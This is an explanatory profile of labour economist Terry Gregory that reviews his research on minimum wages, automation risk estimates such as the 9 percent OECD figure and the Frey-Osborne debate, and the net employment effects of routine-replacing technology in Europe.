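# Terry Gregory: a labour economist's career and research on automation, AI and jobs

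## Who is Terry Gregory, and where has he worked?

Terry Gregory is a labour economist who studies how automation and artificial intelligence (AI) affect employment, wages and the content of work. He works mainly at the Luxembourg Institute of Socio-Economic Research (LISER) and keeps a post at ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, Germany. He is best known for estimating, with two colleagues, that 9 percent of jobs were at high risk of automation. The estimate appeared in a 2016 study for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, when the best-known estimate for the United States was 47 percent. He has since studied whether automation cost Europe jobs overall, what happens to workers when firms buy new technology, and which European firms use AI. He also has an older line of research on minimum wages.

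Much of the automation research depends on distinguishing tasks, jobs and occupations. A task is one activity at work, such as checking an invoice or advising a customer. A job is the bundle of tasks that one worker does, and an occupation is a group of jobs with broadly similar bundles. Two bank clerks share an occupation, but one may spend the day on forms and the other with customers. Economists call a task routine if it follows rules explicit enough to program. Adding up an invoice is therefore routine, but calming an angry customer is not, even for a clerk who does it twenty times a day. Software that adds up invoices changes the clerk's job but doesn't necessarily eliminate it.

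### Education and career

Gregory studied economics at the University of Bonn and at Charles University in Prague. According to a short biography on the World Bank's blog site, he joined ZEW's department for labour markets, human resources and social policy in 2009. ZEW was founded in 1990, and its economists do applied research and advise governments and companies in Germany and at European level.

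He received his doctorate from the University of Regensburg in January 2015, while he was at ZEW. His dissertation was titled *Rising Labour Market Inequality: Regional Disparities and Wage-Setting Institutions*, and his papers from those years cover both subjects in the subtitle. With Melanie Arntz and Florian Lehmer, he studied why skilled workers move to some parts of Germany rather than others, and in 2012 they reported that the chance of finding a job mattered more than the wage. With Roberto Patuelli, he studied how an ageing population can widen the gaps between regions. His work on wage-setting institutions, the rules and bodies that determine pay, was mostly about minimum wages.

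Gregory began working on automation around the time he finished his doctorate. His entry in RePEc, an online index of economics research, includes a 2015 report with Holger Bonin and Ulrich Zierahn that applied the study behind the 47 percent figure to Germany. The OECD study followed a year later.

Gregory then led a research group called "Digital Transformation" at IZA, the Institute of Labor Economics in Bonn. *Terry Gregory*, a page on the French investor-data site Zonebourse, gives his start date there as November 2018. The site is not a strong source and still wrongly lists the IZA post as current, but the date is plausible because his automation papers begin to appear in IZA's discussion paper series in 2019. Before his present post, he also worked as a data scientist in the analytics division of the retailer REWE Group.

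Gregory is now a Research Associate in LISER's labour market department and a Senior Researcher at ZEW. His RePEc entry lists affiliation weights of 90 percent for LISER and 10 percent for ZEW. LISER, a research institute in Esch-sur-Alzette in southern Luxembourg, studies labour markets and other social and economic questions.

He is also a Research Fellow of IZA, a worldwide network of labour economists who work at other institutions. IZA used to include a non-profit institute in Bonn with its own staff, founded in 1998, but the company behind the institute is in liquidation. The network has moved to Luxembourg, where, according to IZA's website, LISER now coordinates it as the IZA@LISER Network.

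Gregory's projects in Luxembourg show that his methods have moved towards large, untidy data. LISER lists him as a co-investigator on a project to automatically sort people's stated affiliations into ISCO, the international classification of occupations, which ran from September 2023 to March 2024. He has the same role in SkiLMeeT, a project on the skills workers need for the green and digital transitions, which is due to end in December 2026. A third project, D4H, is mainly about digital history and runs until 2028. According to the D4H page *Terry Gregory*, his part is to analyse the economic impact of AI using sources such as online job advertisements.

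### The people he works with

Gregory has written nearly all of his papers with co-authors, often the same few people. Melanie Arntz has worked with him since at least 2011, first on regional migration and minimum wages, later on the OECD study and on surveys of technology in German firms. Ulrich Zierahn-Weilage, who earlier published as Ulrich Zierahn, was the third author of the OECD study. He has also worked with Gregory on minimum wages, including two papers from 2022. Library catalogues list some of their papers under both of Zierahn-Weilage's surnames.

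Anna Salomons joined Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage for *Racing With or Against the Machine?*, the study of automation and employment in Europe. They circulated a first version in 2016 and published the paper in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2022.

Gregory has worked with Florian Lehmer and Sabrina Genz on research inside firms. Together with others, they studied how workers adjust when their employers adopt new technologies (2021) and whether the newest technologies reduce routine work (2024). In February 2026, *Fiscal Studies* accepted another paper by the three, which classifies skills with AI to map how technology-intensive German jobs are.

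Gregory's collaborations in Luxembourg are more recent. Christina Gathmann coordinates the IZA network and leads several of the LISER projects in which he takes part. Julio Garbers is his co-author on AI adoption by firms. In March 2026, Garbers and Gregory published a study of its spread across Europe and a shorter piece with Gathmann on Luxembourg and its neighbours.

### Minimum wages

Germany had minimum wages in particular industries long before it introduced a national one in 2015. Researchers can use these to compare an industry that has a wage floor with industries that don't. Gregory mainly studied the minimum wage in roofing. He co-wrote a 2011 evaluation of it with nine others, and later published research on its effects on employment, worker protection and competition.

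In 2013, Bodo Aretz, Arntz and Gregory published *The Minimum Wage Affects Them All* in the *German Economic Review*. The article is about employment spillovers, the effects of a minimum wage on the jobs of roofers who already earned more than the minimum.

In theory, such spillovers can raise or lower demand for skilled workers. Suppose a roofing firm employs several low-paid helpers and one highly skilled roofer, and the wage floor makes the helpers more expensive. The firm may then give more of the work to the skilled roofer, whose labour has become relatively cheap. Economists call this a substitution effect. But the firm's costs have also risen. If it raises its prices, customers order fewer roofs, and this scale effect leaves less work for the whole crew, including the skilled roofer. Which effect is larger depends on how easily skilled workers can replace unskilled ones and how strongly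 customers react to prices.

In their 2022 article in the *Journal of Public Economics*, *When the Minimum Wage Really Bites Hard*, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage found that the minimum wage had a negative net effect on high-skilled workers. The "bite" of a minimum wage is how deeply it cuts into the existing pay distribution. An earlier version from 2020 dealt with top earners and the supply of skills. These subjects are linked because, if a wage floor lowers the reward for being highly skilled, fewer people have reason to acquire the skill or stay in the trade. The research built on a 2014 paper that Gregory wrote alone, in which he estimated quantile treatment effects, which are separate estimates for different points of the wage distribution, such as the bottom tenth, the middle and the top tenth. A single average would hide a gain at the bottom that was cancelled out by a loss at the top.

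The roofing results are better evidence that spillovers can reach the top of the pay scale than that minimum wages usually have this effect. A minimum wage that strongly affects one trade is close to a worst case, and a national minimum that affects a small share of workers need not have the same consequences for the well paid.

In another 2022 paper, Angelika Ganserer, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage studied solo self-employment, in which people work for themselves and employ nobody. A minimum wage covers only employees, so a firm that hires a self-employed tiler does not have to pay it. According to IZA's research news page *Terry Gregory*, the researchers examined the introduction of minimum wages in several German industries and concluded that it had contributed to the rise in solo self-employment.

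Their tool was the synthetic control method, which deals with a basic difficulty: nobody can observe what would have happened in an industry if the minimum wage had never come. The method builds a stand-in from industries that had no minimum wage. If Y(t) is the level of solo self-employment in the affected industry in year t, and Y₁(t) to Yₙ(t) are the levels in n comparison industries, the estimated effect is

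Y(t) − [w₁Y₁(t) + w₂Y₂(t) + … + wₙYₙ(t)]

The weights w₁ to wₙ are zero or positive and add up to one. Researchers choose them so that the weighted mix follows the affected industry as closely as possible in the years before the minimum wage. If the mix and the industry then diverge once the minimum wage arrives, the gap between them is the estimate of its effect. However, the gap would also include the effect of any other change that hit the affected industry in the same years but left the comparison industries alone.

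Through this work, Gregory also joined the debate on Germany's national minimum wage. In 2020 he and four co-authors wrote a 102-page report on its effects on employment and unemployment. According to IZA, Germany's Minimum Wage Commission, which recommends the level of the minimum wage, commissioned the report.

The minimum wage papers and the automation research both deal with how costs affect the demand for labour. In the roofing trade, higher costs reduce sales and therefore the demand for labour. When a machine lowers costs, it increases the demand for labour through higher sales. This effect is central to Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn-Weilage's study of European employment.

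### Advice to governments and the Bundestag's AI commission

Gregory has consulted for the OECD, the European Commission and several German federal ministries. In 2019, for example, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a report on technological innovation and the future of work by Maarten Goos, Gregory and five others.

He also served as an expert for the inquiry commission on artificial intelligence of the Bundestag, the German parliament. The commission, made up of 19 members of parliament and 19 outside specialists, published its final report of roughly 800 pages on 28 October 2020, with 71 dissenting opinions. Gregory was not a member of its working group on labour, education and research, so that group's conclusions are not his own statements. They show what German politicians were being told about AI and jobs two years before ChatGPT.

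The group had little evidence to work with. In the Bundestag's *PG 4 Projektgruppenbericht*, a summary of preliminary findings from September 2020, its majority noted that only 6 percent of companies in Germany used AI or had implemented it, while 22 percent were testing it or planning to. Past waves of automation had not led to large net job losses, because new jobs had more than replaced those that disappeared. The group doubted that this was conclusive, since AI might take over cognitive work that earlier machines could not do. The country could then have sudden job losses in some occupations and a shortage of skilled workers in others. The final report mentions clerks who assess credit or insurance claims, lorry drivers and call centres as likely to face disruption.

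The report also explains why the evidence was so thin. Two members of the commission, the trade unionist Lothar Schröder and the Social Democratic MP René Röspel, reprinted the passage in a collection of extracts for trade union readers (Schröder and Röspel 2020). According to the passage, few employers yet used AI widely, and researchers had to rely on indirect measures of automation or on narrower technologies such as industrial robots. Most of the data described whole industries, so researchers could say little about how individual firms changed their workforces and training, or about what became of the workers. The commission asked for dedicated research funding and regular monitoring of developments in each sector. Gregory was already working on part of the problem. In the same year, he, Arntz, Lehmer, Zierahn-Weilage and seven others documented DIWABE, a dataset on digitalisation and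 changing employment.

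## How did Gregory and his co-authors arrive at 9 percent of jobs at high risk?

Gregory and his colleagues arrived at 9 percent by reworking the 47 percent figure. They took the scores that two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, had given to whole occupations, and used survey data to estimate a separate score for each worker, without reassessing what machines can do.

### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

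Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, started from O*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor that describes the tasks and skills in each occupation. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand, choosing only those they felt most sure about. An occupation got a 1 if state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.

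They then had to extend the labels to another 632 occupations. They thought machines could already do almost any task for which enough data existed, unless the task involved an "engineering bottleneck". One bottleneck is perceiving and handling objects in unstructured places, such as a cluttered home. Another is creativity, because programmers would have to specify what makes a new idea valuable. The third is social intelligence, which people need to negotiate, persuade or care for someone. They represented these bottlenecks with nine O*NET variables, including manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They trained an algorithm on the 70 labelled occupations to relate these variables to the labels, then used it to calculate a score between 0 and 100 percent for all 702 occupations.

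Frey and Osborne classed occupations with scores above 70 percent as high risk. These occupations employed 47 percent of US workers and might become automatable over an unspecified period, perhaps a decade or two.

Bonin, Gregory and Zierahn (2015) explain in *Übertragung der Studie von Frey/Osborne (2013) auf Deutschland* that a score of 90 percent means an estimated 90 percent probability that the experts would call the occupation automatable, not that machines can do 90 percent of its work.

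In a study for the German labour ministry, Bonin and colleagues first applied the US scores to the matching German occupations, which put 42 percent of German workers at high risk. This occupation-based approach gives everyone in an occupation the same risk. But machines take over tasks, and people in the same occupation often do different ones. When the researchers estimated the risk from the tasks each worker reported, the high-risk share fell to 12 percent in Germany and 9 percent in the United States. The OECD study extended this task-based approach to 21 countries the following year.

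### From occupations to individual workers

The data came from PIAAC, the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which asks workers how often they do particular tasks and tests skills such as literacy and numeracy. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, turned the answers into rough shares of working time. They gave each answer a value, such as 1/7 for "less than once a week", then divided each task's value by the worker's total over all tasks.

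Next they had to give each US worker in the survey a Frey-Osborne score. The survey data recorded occupations only by two-digit codes, which group many of the 702 occupations together, so the researchers could not tell which score belonged to which worker. They entered each worker in the data once for every score the code allowed. For example, if a code covered one occupation with a score of 95 percent and another with 20 percent, a worker with that code appeared twice, once with each score.

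A regression relates these candidate scores to what is known about the worker:

yᵢⱼ = β₁xᵢ₁ + β₂xᵢ₂ + … + βₙxᵢₙ + εᵢⱼ

Here i is the worker and j is one of the worker's copies, so yᵢⱼ is one candidate score. The values xᵢ₁ to xᵢₙ are the worker's n characteristics, which are mostly tasks but also include sex, age, education, income, test results and firm size. Each β measures how strongly a characteristic raises or lowers the score, and εᵢⱼ is the part of the score that the characteristics don't explain. The researchers fitted the equation in a form that keeps every prediction between 0 and 100 percent.

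At first, all copies of a worker count equally, so the two copies in the example have a weight of one half each. The regression yields a single prediction for the worker, ŷᵢ, because the copies share the same characteristics. The researchers then calculate a new weight for each copy. For a worker with m copies, it is

wᵢⱼ = f(ŷᵢ − yᵢⱼ) / [f(ŷᵢ − yᵢ₁) + … + f(ŷᵢ − yᵢₘ)]

where f is the bell curve of the normal distribution, which is highest when the prediction and the candidate score coincide. If the prediction for the worker in the example is 35 percent, the candidate score of 20 percent gains weight and the one of 95 percent loses it. The researchers run the regression again with the new weights, and repeat both steps until the weights settle.

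Finally, they applied the US coefficients to workers in the other 20 countries. This assumes that jobs involving the same tasks are equally automatable in every country.

### The results

In the United States, 9 percent of workers had an automatability of at least 70 percent, which was also the average share across the 21 countries. The share was 12 percent in Germany and Austria and 6 percent in Korea and Estonia.

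Differences in the mix of industries and occupations explain little of the variation between countries in the share of jobs at high risk, while education explains more. Austrians' jobs are less automatable than those of Americans with the same education, but Austria still has a higher share at high risk because it has fewer highly educated workers. Countries that invest heavily in information technology also tend to have lower shares. Arntz and her co-authors suggest that firms in these countries may already have automated the easy tasks. If so, a high share partly reflects automation that a country has yet to carry out.

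Within countries, the risk falls steeply with education and income. In the US, 44 percent of workers with only lower secondary education were at high risk, compared with 19 percent of those with upper secondary education and at most 1 percent of university graduates. In Germany, a third of workers in the lowest-paid tenth were at high risk, compared with almost none in the best-paid quarter.

Part of this gradient comes from the method, since education and income are among the characteristics in the regression. If a worker who has not completed upper secondary school scores 70 percent, a worker with a university degree but the same tasks and otherwise identical characteristics would score about 59 percent, and so fall outside the high-risk group. This estimate applies the published coefficient in the logistic form usual for such models.

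Arntz and her co-authors explain the low total by the mix of tasks within occupations supposedly at high risk. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a risk score of 98 percent. But in another US survey, which used finer occupation codes, only 24 percent of these clerks did no group work and had no face-to-face contact in their job. For retail salespeople, the score was 92 percent and the share was only 4 percent.

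The other 76 percent of the clerks are not necessarily safe. A weekly meeting with a client may not protect a job if the clerk spends the rest of the week on ledgers. The regression results also only partly support this explanation, since time spent presenting, training or influencing others lowers a worker's score, but time spent selling raises it.

### Why the 2017 article compares 9 with 38 percent

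The OECD study and Frey and Osborne's differ in their data, occupation codes and statistical model, and in whether they score workers or occupations, so the gap between 9 and 47 percent mixes several effects. In *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, published in *Economics Letters*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017) isolated the effect of the last difference. They found that, other things equal, the high-risk share in the United States drops from 38 to 9 percent once the calculation allows for different tasks within occupations. The 38 percent is their own result for the occupation-based approach, according to an essay Gregory co-wrote, *No need for automation angst but automation policies* (Arnold, Arntz and colleagues, 2018). By this comparison, the move to individual jobs accounts for 29 percentage points, and the difference between 38 and 47 percent must have other causes.

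### Predictions that bunch in the middle

The 29 points may not all reflect real differences between jobs, because a regression predicts an average for people with the same characteristics, and averages are less extreme than the scores that go into them.

Imagine 100 workers, 50 with a score of 95 percent and 50 with a score of 5 percent. Half of them are at high risk. Now suppose that the survey asks about only one task, giving presentations, and that it is a weak guide to the scores. Of the 50 workers who never give presentations, 30 have the high score and 20 the low one. Among the 50 who do, the numbers are reversed. For those who never present, the regression predicts

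(30 × 95 + 20 × 5) / 50 = 59 percent

and for the others 41 percent. The average for all 100 workers is still 50 percent, but nobody is above 70 percent any more. The high-risk group has vanished although no job has changed. If presentations were a good guide, with 45 high scores and 5 low ones among those who never present, the predictions would be 86 and 14 percent, and half of the workers would still be at high risk.

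The amount of bunching therefore depends on how well tasks predict the scores, and in 2015 Bonin and colleagues reported no clear relationship between tasks and scores. The reweighting had improved the match only a little, because workers in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations reported partly similar tasks. The researchers concluded that hard-to-automate tasks occur in all kinds of occupations. They may well be right, but coarse occupation codes and imprecise survey answers would also weaken the relationship, and the regression cannot separate these explanations.

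In *The future of employment revisited*, Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge (2023) tested how much the model matters, using new labels from 35 experts for occupations in Austria. With yes-or-no labels and a model similar to Frey and Osborne's, they put 45 percent of Austrian workers at high risk. With the experts' average opinion and the kind of model Gregory's team had used, they got 12 percent. Both calculations used the tasks of individual workers. When they gave everyone in an occupation the same typical tasks in the second model, the share rose only to 20 percent. Changing the model and labels therefore lowered the share by 33 percentage points, while accounting for variation within occupations lowered it by 8.

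This doesn't confirm the 47 percent, because the yes-or-no calculation used only occupations on which at least three-quarters of the experts agreed. Leaving out the doubtful cases pushes the scores towards the extremes, and Frey and Osborne had also labelled only the occupations they were sure of. The second model predicted unseen cases better, and Lorenz and his co-authors consider the lower shares more plausible. Dengler and Matthes (2015) also reached a low figure, without using the Oxford labels. They classified the tasks of German occupations as routine or non-routine and put 15 percent of jobs at high risk.

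### The 2018 re-estimate and the Oxford reply

Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) addressed the coarse occupation codes in a second OECD paper, *Automation, skills use and training*. They argued that a finer classification and closer attention to the bottlenecks the experts had identified would improve on earlier estimates. They used Canadian PIAAC data with four-digit codes to match workers to the labelled occupations much more precisely, then applied the results to other countries.

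They put 14 percent of jobs at high risk, equivalent to over 66 million workers in 32 countries, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018). A further 32 percent had scores between 50 and 70 percent, so the high-risk figure excludes a large part of the workforce just below the cut-off. For the United States alone, they estimated 10 percent, close to the 9 percent estimated by Gregory's team. Temizel's master's thesis, *Who is at risk of automation?* (2020), reworked their method for 33 countries and also arrived at 14 percent overall and 10 percent for the United States.

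Osborne and Frey replied to both groups in *Automation and the future of work* (April 2018). They doubted that tasks vary enough within occupations to explain the gap, since one cashier's or truck driver's work is much like another's. Even where tasks vary, they argued, firms may simplify the work to suit the machine. Farm labourers in 1900 did slightly different work depending on soil and weather, but in rich countries nearly all ended up using tractors.

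They also objected that Gregory's team used personal characteristics, so that a female taxi driver with a PhD counts as safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. That is a fair criticism of the individual scores, although education and income may partly stand in for tasks that the survey doesn't cover. But the use of personal characteristics explains little of the low US total, because Nedelkoska and Quintini left out demographic variables and still got 10 percent.

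Finally, Osborne and Frey argued that their model was more accurate. When they hid some of the 70 labels from it, it predicted them better than Nedelkoska and Quintini's model did. But the labels apply to whole occupations, so this test cannot show whether jobs differ within an occupation.

Ten days after the reply, Arnold, Gregory and their co-authors published the essay mentioned above. They repeated the comparison of 38 and 9 percent and suggested that workers specialise in different niches that are hard to automate, but did not address the Oxford objections. Frey remained unconvinced, telling the New Statesman (2020) that the OECD had not published enough data to prove that variation within occupations could account for the gap.

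### How the expert labels have aged

Frey and Osborne, Nedelkoska and Quintini, and Gregory's team disagreed about how to spread the risk across workers, but all relied on the same 70 labels from 2013. Frey and Osborne noted that chat programs at that time still failed to convince judges that they were human, and thought it unlikely that machines would take over occupations with complex creative or social tasks in the next decade or two.

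That judgement is out of date in 2026 for work done on a screen. Language models write articles and working software on request, and can argue well enough to change people's minds. In the regression by Arntz and colleagues, writing articles, programming and influencing people are among the tasks that lower a worker's score most. The programming result is especially awkward because Frey and Osborne themselves had expected algorithms to learn to write programs eventually.

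The task-based method changes how risk is distributed within occupations, but it still relies on old judgements of what machines can do. Updating those judgements would probably raise the estimated share of jobs at high risk. It might also narrow the gap in risk between more and less educated workers, because writing, programming and persuading are often graduate work. Physical work in unstructured places has proved harder to automate, so the old judgements may still be more accurate for plumbers than for copywriters.

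A later OECD paper, *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, instead starts from a survey of AI experts about roughly 100 skills and abilities, and links their answers to occupations through O*NET. Such ratings are easier to update as particular abilities improve.

### Why high risk is not the same as job loss

Even an up-to-date score would describe only what is technically possible. ZEW's *Digitisation Challenges Far Fewer Jobs in the OECD Than Expected*, the press release on the 2016 study, accordingly described 9 percent of jobs as "technically automatable" within two decades. The study gives three reasons why 9 percent of jobs will not necessarily disappear.

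First, firms adopt technology slowly. In a 2015 ZEW survey, only 18 percent of German firms were familiar with "Industrie 4.0", the government's project for digitised and connected industry, and 4 percent had started such a project or were about to. A machine also has to be cheaper than the worker it would replace. If automation leaves more people looking for work, wages may fall, which makes the machine less attractive. Legal questions, such as who is liable when a driverless car crashes, cause further delay, and many people may still prefer human carers. Gregory later measured adoption directly, using surveys of firms and information from their websites.

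Workers can also switch tasks. When computers spread through workplaces, most of the change happened within occupations, as people spent less time on routine tasks and more on work that complemented the computers. But the new tasks are often more demanding, and Arntz and her co-authors expected most of the burden of adjusting to fall on workers with few qualifications. They therefore saw inequality and retraining as more pressing problems than mass unemployment.

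The third reason is that machines create new demand for labour. People have to develop and build them. Firms that use them can lower their prices and sell more, and workers who become more productive may earn more and spend the money on other goods and services. A risk score for existing jobs leaves out these effects. Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn-Weilage used data on what had already happened in Europe to find out whether the gains in demand outweigh the jobs lost to machines.

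## Did automation create more jobs in Europe than it destroyed?

Automation created more jobs in Europe than it destroyed between 1999 and 2010, according to *Racing With or Against the Machine?* (Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn, 2016). Two revisions in 2019 and the version published in 2022 also reported a net gain. The size of the gain is much less certain, because the main estimate rose from 1.8 million to 19.6 million jobs in 2019 alone.

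Few economists had tried to estimate automation's effect on total employment before. Most had studied which occupations grow or shrink relative to others. In *Does Productivity Growth Threaten Employment?*, Autor and Salomons (2017) found "little work" on technology and overall employment, and listed Salomons's own paper with Gregory among the few examples.

### The data and the regional pattern

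The study is about routine-replacing technological change, meaning that technology replaces labour in routine tasks as it gets cheaper at doing them. Its employment figures come from the EU Labour Force Survey, a large household survey, and cover 238 regions in 27 European countries. Most of these countries were EU members, but Norway, Switzerland and Iceland are also included. The data exclude farming and the armed forces.

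The researchers used a 1977 US dictionary of occupations to measure how routine each of eight broad occupations is. Office clerks scored highest by a wide margin, followed by machine operators, while managers and professionals scored lowest. The researchers also divided industries into tradable and non-tradable sectors. The tradable sector can sell to customers in other regions and includes manufacturing, finance, transport and business services. The non-tradable sector serves local customers and includes shops, restaurants, building firms, schools and hospitals.

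The September 2019 version of *Racing With or Against the Machine?* first compares regions directly. For every extra percentage point in a region's initial share of routine jobs, its tradable employment grew by 0.12 to 0.24 percent a year less, and its non-tradable employment by 0.18 to 0.27 percent more. Total employment showed no clear relationship with that share. But this comparison can't show what happened to Europe as a whole, because a region that automates may win customers from its neighbours. The researchers built a model to account for such trade.

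### How cheaper machines affect jobs

In the model, machines that do routine tasks get cheaper every year. Firms in the tradable sector use them in place of workers, which is the displacement effect (the papers call it the substitution effect). As their costs fall, firms cut their prices. Customers at home and in other regions buy more, so the firms need more workers, which is the product demand effect. Higher sales also raise local incomes, and people spend part of the extra money on meals, haircuts and other local services. The jobs this creates in the non-tradable sector are the spillover effect.

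The September 2019 version has the simplest formula. For one region, the change in labour demand is

−D + σD + σD × (N/T)

where the three terms are the displacement, product demand and spillover effects. D is the number of jobs displaced, and T and N are the numbers of workers in the tradable and non-tradable sectors. The Greek letter σ (sigma) measures how strongly customers react to prices: if a region's prices fall by 1 percent, its sales rise by σ percent.

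Take an imaginary region with 1,000 tradable workers, 400 of them in routine jobs, and 1,500 non-tradable workers. Machines account for 25 percent of the cost of each task, and the price of routine machines falls by 20 percent. The displacement effect is

D = 0.25 × 0.20 × 400 = 20 jobs

Routine tasks are now 5 percent cheaper. Since they account for 40 percent of the tradable sector's costs, its prices fall by 2 percent. If σ is 1.5, sales rise by 3 percent and the sector needs 3 percent more workers, or 30. If local income also rises by 3 percent and people spend a constant share of it on local services, those services need 3 percent more workers too, or 45. The region loses 20 jobs and gains 75, a net gain of 55.

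The net effect on jobs can be negative if customers are less responsive. If σ were 0.3, the region would still lose 20 jobs but gain only 6 in the tradable sector and 9 in local services. Gains equal losses when σ equals the tradable sector's share of employment, which is 0.4 in this region.

### How the researchers estimated each effect

To estimate the displacement effect, they compared employment growth in routine and other occupations within the tradable sector, holding regional output, costs and wages constant. Employment in routine occupations grew 2.8 percent a year more slowly.

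This gap understates the displacement. When routine tasks get cheaper, firms also organise production to use more of them, which saves some routine jobs. To correct for this, the researchers in effect divide the gap by 1 − η, where η (eta) measures how easily firms can replace one kind of task with another. With their estimate of 0.62 for η, this multiplies the gap by about 2.6. As η approaches 1, the estimated displacement grows without limit.

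They estimated σ by relating each region's output to its production costs and to the size of the markets it can reach. Because a boom in output can itself drive up costs, they also predicted each region's costs from national cost trends in each industry and the region's initial mix of industries. The predicted costs of a steel region, for example, would mostly follow the national trend for steel. Their preferred estimate of σ was 1.5.

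The spillover effect follows from σ and the relative size of the two sectors, together with an assumption about who spends the extra income, so it does not have to be estimated separately.

### The results in each version

The main figures, in millions of jobs, assume that all the extra income stays in the region where firms earn it:

| Version | Measure | Displacement | Product demand | Spillover | Net |
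|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Labour demand | −9.6 | +8.7 | +12.4 | +11.6 |
| January 2019 | Labour demand | −4.6 | +4.0 | +5.6 | +5.0 |
| January 2019 | Employment | −1.6 | +1.4 | +2.0 | +1.8 |
| September 2019 | Labour demand | −22.3 | +33.6 | +49.8 | +61.1 |
| September 2019 | Employment | −6.0 | +9.1 | +16.6 | +19.6 |

Labour demand is the number of workers that firms want at given wages. If too few people are available, firms bid up wages and fill only some of the jobs. The 2016 version does not account for this limit on hiring. In 2019 the researchers assumed, based on earlier research, that a 1 percent rise in wages increases labour supply by 0.5 percent, and used this to convert labour demand into employment. The 2016 figure of 11.6 million is therefore comparable with the September 2019 figure for labour demand, 61.1 million, and not with the 19.6 million, which measures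 employment.

Much of the variation comes from η. Its estimated value was 0.66 in 2016 and fell to 0.29 in the January 2019 version of *Racing With or Against the Machine?*, after the researchers added wages to the calculation. The drop in η alone is enough to halve the displacement effect, and the other two effects with it. By September the estimate was back at 0.62. The researchers had also changed how they measured routine work, and their estimate of σ had risen from 0.86 to 1.5.

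Gregory and his co-authors also changed their interpretation of the results. In January, they called their estimates "modest" compared with total employment growth of 23 million in the 27 countries over the period, and said that technology need not be the main driver of job growth. In September, they called technology "a key driver". Their estimate for the tradable sector also changed, from a loss of about 0.2 million jobs to a gain of 3 million.

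The September version also has a very wide 90 percent confidence interval for the employment gain, from 4 million to 102 million jobs. The upper end is about half of all the jobs in the data. The evidence for a net gain is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular number.

The researchers checked their predicted changes in regional employment rates against the actual ones. Regions predicted to do better tended to do so, but the predictions explained only 8 percent of the differences between regions, or 31 percent without the most extreme cases.

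Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn-Weilage published the journal article, *Racing With or Against the Machine?*, in 2022 with a new subtitle about the role of trade. In the abstract they again report strong displacement and net employment growth, but they give no number of jobs, so the working-paper totals should not be taken as the published result.

### Why it matters who receives the gains

All the totals in the table are upper bounds. For these, the researchers included profits and assumed that firms' owners spend them in the region where the firms operate. For the lower bound, they assumed that all profits leave Europe and only wages add to spending there.

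In the imaginary region, the tradable sector loses 20 jobs and gains 30. If everyone earns the same, its wage bill rises by 1 percent, so local services gain 15 jobs instead of 45, and the region's net gain falls from 55 jobs to 25. If σ were 0.9, the tradable sector would lose 20 jobs and gain only 18. Wage income would shrink, local services would lose 3 jobs, and the region would lose 5 jobs overall. With equal wages, the lower bound is positive only if σ is above 1.

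In the 2016 version, counting only wages cuts the gain in labour demand from 11.6 million to 1.9 million jobs. In the September 2019 version, it cuts the employment gain from 19.6 million to 12.2 million jobs, with a confidence interval from a loss of 6 million to a gain of 75 million. The September data also don't show clearly whether σ is above 1, because other ways of predicting costs and market size gave values from 0.5 to 2.2. The researchers trusted the lowest value less because it came from a weaker predictor of costs.

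Gregory and his co-authors prefer the upper bound. They consider it extreme to assume that no profits return to Europe, and they point out that their spillover is close to an independent estimate. In the September version, each new tradable job from higher product demand leads to 1.8 local service jobs, while the economist Enrico Moretti had found 1.6 in US cities. But this agreement is weak support for the upper bound. The formula multiplies the product demand effect by N/T to get the spillover, so the ratio of service jobs to tradable jobs mostly reflects the relative sizes of the two sectors and would be much the same if the estimate of σ were badly wrong.

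Only some owners of European firms live in Europe and spend their profits there, so the true figure probably lies between the bounds. The researchers did not have the data on income flows between regions needed to work out where.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that only the tradable sector uses machines. The researchers justify this by noting that industries such as business services adopted information technology faster than personal services did. Still, the assumption leaves out self-checkouts in supermarkets and booking software in hotels. If machines also took over work in local services, extra spending there would create fewer jobs.

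The model also covers only trade between European regions, which made up about 70 percent of European trade, and uses German data to estimate transport costs. It leaves out the fall in trade barriers during the period, including China's entry into the World Trade Organization. It assumes that people spend the same share of their income on local services however rich they become, but the researchers cite earlier evidence that relaxing this assumption makes little difference.

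The results also describe the long run. An office clerk who loses a job in 2003 may not be the person a restaurant hires in 2008, and the model does not account for the years of unemployment in between.

Technology can also create jobs through new tasks, which the model omits. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, argue that new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines have offset displacement. They call this the reinstatement effect. In the 19th century, for example, technology created work for machinists, repairmen and conductors. Gregory and his co-authors work with a fixed list of tasks, so they may credit lower prices and higher spending with some jobs that came from new kinds of work. The difference matters for the future because cheaper products don't guarantee new tasks.

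Finally, the data end in 2010, long before language models. The study is about machines that follow explicit rules, and by its measure of routine work, professionals are the hardest to replace. Lower prices and higher incomes could still create jobs when AI automates professional work, but these estimates don't show that the new jobs would again outnumber those lost.

### Contrary evidence from industrial robots

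Results for industrial robots are less reassuring. Acemoglu and Restrepo found in 2017 that robots reduced employment in US local labour markets, and Francesco Chiacchio and two colleagues found the same for six EU countries in 2018. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, among others, found no overall loss of jobs.

Gregory and his co-authors address this disagreement in the September 2019 version, replying that a particular technology may destroy more jobs than it creates even if routine-replacing technology as a whole does not. Robots are a small part of routine-replacing technology, most of which is ordinary computing, so both findings can be true. But the robot studies compare places that bought more robots with places that bought fewer, while the European total comes from a model. A reader who doubts the model's assumptions has reason to give the robot studies more weight.

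Research on individual workers is also mixed. *Automation Firm Size and Skill Groups*, a study of Portuguese firms, cites evidence that automation harmed low- and middle-educated workers in the Netherlands, and describes economists as "far from a consensus" on its effects. Automation could harm these workers and still create more jobs than it destroys, since the new jobs may go to other people.

### Policy proposals

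Gregory's policy arguments from these years are about the people who lose out rather than a shortage of jobs. He made them in joint articles, so they are not necessarily what he would propose alone.

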